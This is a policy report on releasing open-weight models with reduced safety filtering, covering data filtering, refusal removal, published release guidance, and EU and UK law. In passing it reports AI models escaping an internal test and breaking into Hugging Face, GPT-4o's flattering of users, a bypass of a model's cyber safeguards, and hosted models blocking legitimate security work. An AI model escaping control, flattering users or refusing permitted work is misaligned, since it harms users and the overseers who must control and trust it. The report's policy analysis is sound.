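# Responsible Release of Open-Weight Models with Reduced Safety Filtering

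## What lightly filtered open models are and what control ends at release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing such a model, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests, and some also remove dangerous material from its training data. A lightly filtered model is an open-weight model released with few built-in refusals, with little harmful material removed from its training data, or both. Security researchers, fiction writers and some criminals look for these models. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or take it back, so the developer has to do nearly everything it can about misuse before release.

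Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. American companies also publish weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Open weights alone do not make a model open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. The distinction matters for filtering because people who have only the weights cannot check developers' accounts of what they left out of the training data.

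### Where a model's knowledge and its refusals come from

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. The developer sets the weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and each error shifts the weights slightly. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions or refuse them.

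Post-training shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model, or trains it further, on a set of ideal responses. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge earlier, in pretraining, and that developers have trouble removing it afterwards.

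### Three places to filter

A developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or put separate classifiers around the finished model. The gpt-oss release involved all three in some form. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining text by reusing filters from its closed model GPT-4o. In post-training, it taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice.

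A classifier is a separate program that reads each request or draft answer and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. OpenAI builds system-level protections into the models it serves itself. With gpt-oss, it left those protections to others and warned developers and businesses that they would need extra safeguards in some settings to match them.

Some of these filters are easier to remove after release than others. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes safeguards built into the model from the "scaffolding" around it, which a user can trivially disable. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they are part of the download, but other people can remove them quickly and cheaply. Knowledge left out of the training data is harder to restore. AISI counts training-data curation as one of the two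 most important techniques for open-weight releases, alongside audits in which the auditor has full access to the model.

The filters are also independent of one another, which much public discussion of "uncensored" models misses. A model can answer every request and still be of little help with a pathogen because the relevant papers were never in its training text. Another model can refuse requests for information it does contain. The label "uncensored" describes only refusals, so a downloader cannot use it to judge what information a model contains.

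A model trained on filtered data may still know what the filter was meant to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains. It does not produce lasting changes in simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, and it has failed on some niche science topics. They also report that Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering would work for offensive hacking, because people who defend networks use the same knowledge.

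*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which sets out the AI company Thinking Machines' release policy, suggests why filtering training data may be easier in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in that field consists of specific protocols, conditions and reagents that a model learns from particular documents, so a developer could perhaps remove those documents without harming ordinary use. The company calls this a hypothesis and acknowledges that a capable enough model might work out the removed information itself.

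### Four routes to a lightly filtered model

Some lightly filtered models are base models that a developer publishes before any refusal training, so nobody had to remove refusals from them. The developer may still have filtered their training data carefully.

In other cases, a developer completes post-training but builds in few refusals, at least on some subjects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of hacking ability on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but the refusals did not persist. This result covers only cyber tasks, and either model may be much stricter on other subjects.

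A third party can also fine-tune someone else's model to comply with more requests, and the Dolphin family is the best-known example. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of altered models and the software built on them, says the company Venice.ai commissioned a Dolphin version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses 2.2% of the time. Venice sells access to such models alongside mainstream ones, so the demand is commercial as well as hobbyist.

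Finally, anyone can take a model that its developer trained to refuse, remove the refusals, and publish the result as a derivative (an altered version of another developer's weights).

On Hugging Face, where many open models are shared, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, by fine-tuning or otherwise. How a model came to be lightly filtered matters for release guidance, because only the developer who runs pretraining can filter the pretraining data. Someone who fine-tunes a Mistral model starts from finished weights and inherits whatever the model learned from Mistral's data, including anything dangerous. That person can choose the fine-tuning data carefully, test the result and document it, but cannot be confident that the model has forgotten what it learned in pretraining.

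### What people want them for

The clearest example comes from security work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company's responders wanted a language model to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models. The requests were full of real attack commands and were blocked by the providers' guardrails, which could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept attacker data and stolen credentials in-house, and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

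David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded from this that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's reading seems right. GLM-5.2 is an ordinary developer release, so the case supports having a capable model at hand that does not refuse security work, but it provides little evidence about the value of a model that refuses nothing.

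People who study or police harmful content may also need lightly filtered models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. In the same piece, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium in Nebraska, said that law enforcement might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. Moderation does not always require a lightly filtered model, though. OpenAI fine-tuned the ordinary gpt-oss weights to make its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy.

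People also use lightly filtered models for fiction and a wide range of general tasks. 10a Labs examined 1,643 public software projects that rely on models without refusals. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Another 92 projects, mostly small personal efforts with few followers, offered sexually explicit role-play or storytelling. The AI classifier that sorted the projects labeled a quarter of them openly malicious and the rest ambiguous. No human checked its results, so all these shares are rough.

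Many of these uses stem from irritation with chatbots that refuse innocuous requests. Some people also make a political argument. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals told Michigan Public's interviewer that "a very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. Companies make a milder case for open weights in general. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban them. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

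### What worries their critics

The letter came days after news that the intruder at Hugging Face was a set of closed OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. Perrigo wrote that safety advocates saw this as a warning about what open models might do once they catch up, since people can remove their guardrails. They may catch up soon. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on its cyber tests by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The current gap is the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities may circulate without the same safeguards.

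Counter-terrorism researchers worry about the encouragement these models can give users, as well as the information. Hunter said it was jarring to watch an altered model cheer on a user who wanted to build a bomb, and he feared the effect on someone with no other company. Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman who attended a demonstration of such models in April 2026, said he was frightened by how readily available they were.

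It is hard to establish how often any of this leads to harm, because the models run on private computers and leave their developers no record. Michigan Public's reporters acknowledge that their evidence, a boast in an extremist chat room and a recommendation on a crime forum, is anecdotal. The harm from image generators is better documented. Casper and colleagues cite findings that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That harm is already happening, with models far less capable than the ones that dominate the debate over hacking and bioweapons.

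### What ends when the weights are public

The operator of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. This gives the operator five ways to control the model after release.

| Control | What the operator of a closed model can do | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | Look for misuse in the requests that pass through its servers | Download counts and public derivatives, but no view of private copies |
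| Blocking requests | Run classifiers that users cannot switch off | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a classifier |
| Suspending users | Close an account | A licence or usage policy, with no account to close |
| Correcting the model | Replace the version that everybody uses | A better version that people may or may not adopt |
| Withdrawing the model | Stop serving it | A halt to official downloads, while existing copies keep working |

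A developer can no longer watch, block or suspend the use of any copy that runs on someone else's machine. It can still correct or withdraw the model, but with less effect. AISI points out that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. A developer that also offers the model as an online service keeps all five controls over that service, but users who dislike them can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

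Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how control differs between hosted and open-weight models. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI can take neither step with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had acknowledged at release that it could not add protections later or revoke access if attackers altered the weights.

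The GPT-4o episode also shows that testing before launch can miss faults. OpenAI's evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It found the fault because it was monitoring the model after release, and could reverse the change within days. The same checks would have passed the model if OpenAI had been releasing its weights for public download.

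Access to a closed model can be withdrawn abruptly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 one day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Because those weights are public, no government order could now cut off access to GLM-5.2 in the same way.

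A closed operator's controls can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers against current safeguards at around half when they had ten attempts. Some users choose open weights because nobody can take them back, and AISI lists among their benefits a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. A hospital or laboratory may want this permanence, even though it alarms a security agency.

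How much the loss of control matters depends on a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Thinking Machines judged its open-weight model Inkling largely by marginal risk, though it called a finding of no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient".

A developer about to publish a lightly filtered model therefore has to ask what guidance for the release should cover on data selection, testing and documentation, and how far that work can replace the control that ends on release day.

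## What published guidance asks of developers

Several organisations have published voluntary guidance for developers on releasing open-weight models responsibly, although the EU's AI Act also places legal duties on some of the same developers. The organisations agree on most of the practices they recommend, but they rarely say how good the results must be before a developer may publish a model. They also offer very little guidance to people who modify someone else's model to refuse less.

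### Who wrote the guidance

The oldest document is *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It addressed model providers, the organisations that train and distribute large general-purpose models. In April 2024, Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on everyone else who handles an open model. This led to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published that July, which assigns 15 practices to providers, adapters (people who fine-tune or optimise someone else's model), hosts and app developers.

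In November 2024, Partnership on AI expanded its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* and turned the list into a checklist for open releases. The organisation's index of its work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, shows no later revision. The organisation's 2026 follow-up instead covers 13 large providers and the effects of their models. Smith (2026) writes in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that nobody yet knows how common harms and serious incidents are.

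AISI's 2025 post is more technical. It covers technical safeguards and procedures such as audits, and its ratings of them are AISI researchers' best guesses. Casper and colleagues build on work by AISI and Partnership on AI. They describe 16 unsolved research problems in five groups: curating training data, training models to resist tampering (altering published weights to remove limits or add harmful abilities), testing models under tampering, staged deployment, and tracing models after release. Four of the paper's authors work at AISI, so agreement between these two documents is weaker evidence than it seems.

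The five groups from Casper and colleagues cover only machine-learning techniques that a user cannot trivially switch off. They leave out model cards, incident reporting and withdrawal, which the paper stresses may be just as important. A developer who used the groups as a checklist could therefore publish a model with no documentation.

*Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is written for governments as much as for developers. It recommends widening access to a model only as evidence of its safety builds up.

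Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) covers only child sexual abuse and is the most precise of the documents. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, wrote it with the network All Tech Is Human and several companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI. Each recommendation has a label showing which actors it applies to and whether it applies to open models, closed models or both.

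*All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten companies behind the principles, including Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, which all publish weights. The commitments are loose. Meta (2024), for example, promised to follow the principles "as appropriate", though Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to yearly public reports from 2025.

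| Practice | Partnership on AI | AISI | Casper and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues | Thorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Providers should; adapters have a secondary role. No threshold | Developers; one of AISI's two top priorities. No threshold | Developers and researchers. No threshold | No request | Developers, including individuals, avoid sources with a known risk of child abuse material |
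| Safeguard-removed tests | Providers can; adapters and app developers have a secondary role. A "higher bar" than for closed models, undefined | Crucial for open-weight releases. No pass mark | Necessary for judging real risk. No standard method yet | Developers assess risk before any release; no particular test | Developers test for child abuse content throughout development; no mention of removing safeguards first |
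| Staged release | Providers could; frontier models that act as agents should start restricted | An option for developers | Developers; technical methods of partial access. No threshold | Developers, for models above safety thresholds that nobody has yet set | Developers. No threshold |
| Documentation | Providers can; adapters have a secondary role. No threshold | Developers, with a sample checklist. No threshold | Outside the scheme, though the authors urge fuller reporting | No request to developers | Developers and hosts add a child-safety section to model cards |
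| Incident reporting | Providers, hosts and app developers should; adapters have a secondary role | No request | Outside the scheme | National agencies | Hosts take reports from users; developers and platforms report abuse material to the authorities |
| Follow-up after release | Providers should watch public forums and, with hosts, plan for withdrawal | Developers can halt downloads and offer a safer replacement | Researchers and developers trace copies and derivatives; withdrawal is outside the scheme | National agencies track misuse | Hosts reassess the models they carry and remove any built to produce abuse material |

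### How much the guidance demands

Partnership on AI's checklist says that providers "should" filter their data, "can" test for misuse and "could" stage the release. A developer can therefore follow it fully and still skip the testing and staged release, which would reveal the most about what the model can do. AISI is firmer about testing, calling a worst-case test of a deliberately altered model "a crucial step". It also wants auditors to have the full weights, because someone who can only send prompts cannot find out what the model would do after tampering.

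Even where the guidance firmly calls for a test, it does not specify what result should stop a release. Partnership on AI acknowledged in a 2024 paper that nobody had yet worked out the risk thresholds that would count against opening a model. AISI lists keeping a high-risk system closed as one of its techniques, but does not define high risk. Özcan and colleagues say government safety institutes should set the thresholds.

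The only capability trigger in Partnership on AI's guidance is outdated. The guidance advises providers to begin with restricted access if a frontier model can learn on its own beyond what current AI can do, or if it acts directly in the world as an agent. Agents were new in 2023 but are now common, so the advice, read literally, would cover most leading open-weight releases.

Thorn comes closest to a usable rule for when not to release a model, which it addresses to hosts. Thorn says a host should refuse any model trained specifically to produce child abuse imagery. If an assessment finds that a host's own general model could produce such imagery, the host should withhold it until its makers fix the problem. If they cannot, the host should keep the weights private and offer the model only as an online service with filters.

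The documents also disagree about what to filter out of the training data. Partnership on AI's list includes hate speech, explicit material, personal information and content that infringes intellectual property. AISI focuses on knowledge of subjects such as offensive hacking and biological threats. Thorn wants child abuse material removed, and asks developers of open image, video and audio models to try to keep children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. A developer building a model for adult fiction, or for recognising hate speech, could follow AISI and Thorn in full, but not Partnership on AI. AISI's and Thorn's lists are a better starting point for such a developer because they cover the material most likely to contribute to serious harm and let the developer decide what else to filter based on the model's purpose.

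Staged release means different things in different documents. Partnership on AI describes offering a model as a monitored online service for a period before releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical options between closed and fully open release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server or tying it to approved hardware. They doubt that some of these are practical. Current methods for running a model in encrypted form can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. Özcan and colleagues would give the riskiest models only to researchers whose credentials have been checked, as the medical repositories dbGaP and UK Biobank do with sensitive data, and would let others experiment in sandboxes that never expose the weights.

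After release, much of the work passes from developers to hosts. Thorn's recommendations to scan prompts and outputs for abuse, and to act against users who break the rules, apply only to closed models. Partnership on AI asks hosts to make harmful models harder to find, but notes that hosts' sanctions work better against uploaders, who need an account, than against downloaders. It also suggests a licence that forbids harmful uses, but concedes that such licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military purposes even though its terms forbid this.

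### Three developers

A large lab could do nearly everything in the table before release. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and tested altered versions for worst-case abilities. A lab that already runs an online service can use it to stage a release, and has staff who can read incident reports. Casper and colleagues think the obstacle is that private companies gain little from building durable safeguards for open models. They add that some major open-weight developers do not reliably promise legal protection to outsiders who test their models in good faith, and that some put up legal or technical barriers to this testing. A lab could easily remove those barriers.

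A university group has less money but could do well on data and documentation. AISI researched data filtering with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, so this work is not limited to companies. In a 2024 submission to the US government, Hugging Face cited the open research project BigCode as an example of documentation. BigCode published a card covering its funding, the reasons for its main design choices, its handling of cybersecurity risks, and the pay of the people who labelled its data. Its developers also removed known malware from the training data of a later model to make that model harder to misuse.

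The group would find staged release and outside audits harder. Running a model as a monitored service takes servers and someone to watch the logs, possibly for months after a grant has ended. A gated download, which requires users to identify themselves or accept conditions first, is a cheaper substitute that Hugging Face already offers. The group would have a record of who asked for the model but could not see what they do with it. Partnership on AI accepts that review before upload is a poor fit for projects that train in public from the first day, and a private trial period would suit them no better.

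An individual who fine-tunes an existing model to refuse less and uploads the result can do little about the knowledge it inherits from the parent model, and cannot carry out a full audit. But ordinary testing becomes more informative, because the published model refuses so little that testing it is close to testing a model with its safeguards removed. The developer can also write a model card that names the parent model, provide an address for complaints, and take the upload down if something goes wrong.

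Partnership on AI treats a developer who reduces an open model's safety filtering in two incompatible ways. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model is an adapter, with a secondary role in data filtering, testing, documentation, incident reporting and withdrawal. But the 2024 paper also gives "removing safety guardrails from open foundation models" as its example of intentional misuse, and suggests responding to misuse with public-safety measures such as biosecurity controls. The checklist's only advice to adapters about existing safeguards is that they could try to preserve or strengthen them. Its examples of adapters' work include a medical version of Llama but no model meant to refuse less. Under this guidance, a security researcher who wants a model that will discuss attack code should, in effect, not make one.

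The other general documents do not fill this gap. AISI and Casper and colleagues treat people who strip out refusals as the threat that developers must plan for. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, but address their release advice to the original developers. None of these documents covers which refusals a modifier should keep, which tests to repeat after fine-tuning, how to describe the missing refusals on the model card, or whether to tell the parent model's developer.

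Thorn is the exception, because its definition of a developer includes individuals. It asks a solo fine-tuner to keep abuse material out of the fine-tuning data, test the model and describe its child-safety measures on the model card. Thorn also wants each round of testing to leave a model less able to produce abusive content, including text used to groom children. Someone could therefore loosen a model's refusals on hacking or fiction and still comply, but could not remove every refusal. Testing is difficult in practice because attempts to produce abuse imagery can break the law. Thorn tells developers to consult a lawyer, whom a hobbyist is unlikely to have, but it also describes checks that never display an image.

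A host's own rules may influence this developer more than any of the guidance does. Hugging Face told the US government that it requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. The rule applies equally to hobbyists and labs because it depends on how widely a model has spread. Its weakness is that the requirement begins only after 10,000 copies are already in circulation.

### Who has to prove what

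Without agreed thresholds, someone has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Özcan and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer. They would open a model only if credible evidence showed that its risks can be managed, and they conclude that a model that "cannot be released safely" must not be released.

Their main reason is that release is permanent, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later. They also argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far proves little, because models' abilities are rising and nobody tracks them systematically, so the public may learn that a model was dangerous only after people have misused it.

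Leaving the decision to each company has also produced inconsistent results. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure the abilities that worried Anthropic, which weakens the comparison, as Özcan and colleagues partly concede.

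Hugging Face's submission predates *Beyond the Binary* by more than a year and starts from the opposite presumption. Hugging Face argues that in most cases open-weight models carry much the same risks as other software, and it judges them by their marginal risk. By that measure, publishing weights adds danger only if the misuse depends on fine-tuning that an online service would not permit, software can easily recognise the harmful output, and the service's safeguards withstand simple evasion. If those safeguards fail anyway, keeping the weights private achieves little. The success rate for skilled attackers given in the International AI Safety Report lends this argument some support.

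Hugging Face also describes what the public would lose without open weights. Outside researchers need weights to study memorised private data, hidden bias and energy use, and developers have reasons to play down faults in their own products. The company cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, but that figure covers ordinary software and is weak evidence for the value of one more AI model. Özcan and colleagues also rely on indirect evidence of benefits. They find few studies of open-weight models, so they infer the gains from open science and open-source code.

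Hugging Face responds to concerns about permanence by arguing that a host can attach warnings to a model, restrict downloads or remove it, which drastically reduces its availability. It adds that a company may hesitate to withdraw a closed model that its products depend on. Both points are fair, but neither helps with the most serious misuse, which one determined person with a saved copy can carry out.

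Hugging Face's better argument is that nobody yet knows how to produce the proof of safety its opponents want. It told the government that release decisions had no settled standards, that evaluation methods were immature, and that any single cut-off, such as the amount of computing used in training, would be a poor guide to a model's ability. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety under those conditions could amount to banning release.

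Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to develop the missing tests. Until then, they would give researchers restricted access so that study could continue without a public release. They expect most models to stay open and do not ask anyone to withdraw existing ones. They also accept that some future models might never qualify for public release, which would leave most of the world without them.

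The two sides are closer on restricted access than their starting points suggest, since Hugging Face also recommends gated downloads and secure research environments for sensitive cases. They disagree about publishing training data. Hugging Face says this usually reduces risk, because outsiders can see what the model learned and where the dangers lie. Özcan and colleagues reply that it also makes it easier to retrain a model for misuse. This concern is stronger for a lightly filtered model, whose dataset may contain material that other developers remove. Hugging Face mentions a compromise that lets outsiders search a dataset without receiving a copy.

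The burden of proof should depend on what a release adds. Hugging Face's argument from marginal risk is weakest for a lab about to publish the most capable open model yet, because there is no comparable public model to compare it with. The argument is much stronger for a hobbyist who loosens the refusals of a model that has been public for a year, since anyone could already have done the same. The hobbyist should still have to show that the fine-tuning added no new dangerous ability. The parent model's developer should have had to justify releasing its existing abilities, since only that developer could have withheld them from the public.

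## What the law requires of publishers and modifiers

The law, like the voluntary guidance, places most of its demands on the developer who trains a model. In the EU, that developer must document a general-purpose model and, if the model is large enough, test it for serious risks. Someone who later fine-tunes the model to refuse less usually has no duties under these rules. The EU and the UK have also legislated against AI tools that make certain sexual images, whoever builds them. The US has only a voluntary federal scheme, which reportedly leaves out open models.

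### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the authorities began enforcing it a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act's obligations for these models. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

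A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, individual calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes about that much computation, so most current chat models qualify.

The provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the EU market under their own name, has four basic duties:

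- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. An individual can be a provider, and so can someone who charges nothing. When a developer uploads a model to a hosting platform, the provider is the developer, not the platform.

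None of these duties concerns what a model refuses. Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Fines for breaking any of the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a recall, but if the weights are already public, this could stop only the official downloads.

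Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. They describe its core safety measures as advice for every general-purpose model, but the Act requires safety work only for models with systemic risk. Other developers may sign up to the safety commitments voluntarily. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must explain to the AI Office how it complies by other means, and can expect more questions.

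### What open-source developers are excused from

A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or downstream companies, or appoint an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it does not help a lab releasing one of the largest open models. A developer also loses it if the licence limits the model to research, forbids redistribution or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. Charging for access, or offering the model only on a site that carries paid advertising, also disqualifies the developer. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

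The European Commission allows a developer to verify users before they download a model, provided the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country. The licence can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. But the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data is used only for the model's security, so a developer who used email addresses from a gated download for marketing could lose the exemption.

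### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who alters another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of significance is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The new provider's basic duties then cover only the modification, such as the new training data. A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

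The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach this level. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Compute is a poor measure of the change that matters most for lightly filtered models. Removing refusals takes little compute, as AISI has pointed out, but it can greatly change what a model will help people do. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a derivative that never refuses might meet the systemic risk criterion with almost no training. The guidelines call the one-third rule "indicative", so the Commission could in principle depart from it, but nothing in the FAQ suggests that it will.

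The Commission makes large modifiers responsible because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how they would change the systemic risk. But the removal of refusals is foreseeable, so a lab with a systemic-risk model has good reason to include it in its own risk assessment before publishing the weights.

### The ban on nudification systems

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 8, 2026, amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

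A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for making such material. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes the material without significant technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the material, so using a poorly safeguarded system for lawful purposes does not break it. A tool for making adult imagery can be lawful if the adults depicted have consented or are unidentifiable and the tool has adequate safeguards.

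It is unsettled whether the ban covers published weights. The ban applies to "AI systems", and under the AI Act a model is typically one component of a system. A nudification website is clearly a system, and a downloadable program that combines a model with an interface very probably is too, but a file of weights alone may not be.

The regulation's explanatory recitals give some support to a wider reading. They list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and both happen before release. They also say that any correction after misuse should be reasonable for the way a provider distributes the system, "such as open-source releases", though that phrase could refer only to open-source apps.

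*Targeted and Ignored*, an October policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, urges the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models too (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The brief evidently treats the point as unsettled. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027.

Until the Commission or a court decides, anyone publishing an image model would be wise to assume the ban applies. Modifiers face more risk than original developers, who have a defence if their model produces abusive images only after significant technical changes. A modifier who makes those changes and publishes the result has no such defence, because the next user can produce the images without changing anything.

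### The UK offences and who may test

Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which clearly covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years, and the Act contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. In August 2026 the official text still marked all three offences as not yet in force.

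Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the government told the House of Lords it was targeting fine-tuned models that had been legal until then. The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, so a general image model that criminals misuse should fall outside it. A supplier has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was. A host is protected if it did not know what the model was and removes it promptly after finding out.

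A separate provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers people who make or supply nudification tools. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think they made or supplied the tool for that use. A model card that advertised such a use would presumably count against its writer. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

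Developers have been unable to test whether their models can produce child abuse images because making or possessing such images is a crime, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. In November 2025 the government proposed a legislative amendment that would let it authorise designated bodies, including AI developers and child protection organisations, to test models. The plan also covers protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) adds that a group of experts would oversee the testing to prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers.

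A developer who wants to run this test in the UK therefore needs authorisation, even if its intentions are good. The new image-generator offence has defences for the intelligence services, the regulator Ofcom and people working to prevent or investigate crime. An unauthorised developer could argue that testing prevents crime, but would have to prove that this was its purpose. The sensible course is to leave the test to an authorised body and otherwise rely on clean training data and checks that produce no images. The government used the same bill to criminalise possessing guidance on making this material with AI, so a test report should record the result without explaining how to reproduce it.

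The new EU ban allows red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) where national law provides a defence, so a developer must check the law of its own member state. Tests for non-consensual imagery are easier to arrange, since the ban does not cover images of an adult who has explicitly agreed. None of these rules on sexual imagery restricts tests for hacking ability or knowledge of weapons.

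### The voluntary US framework

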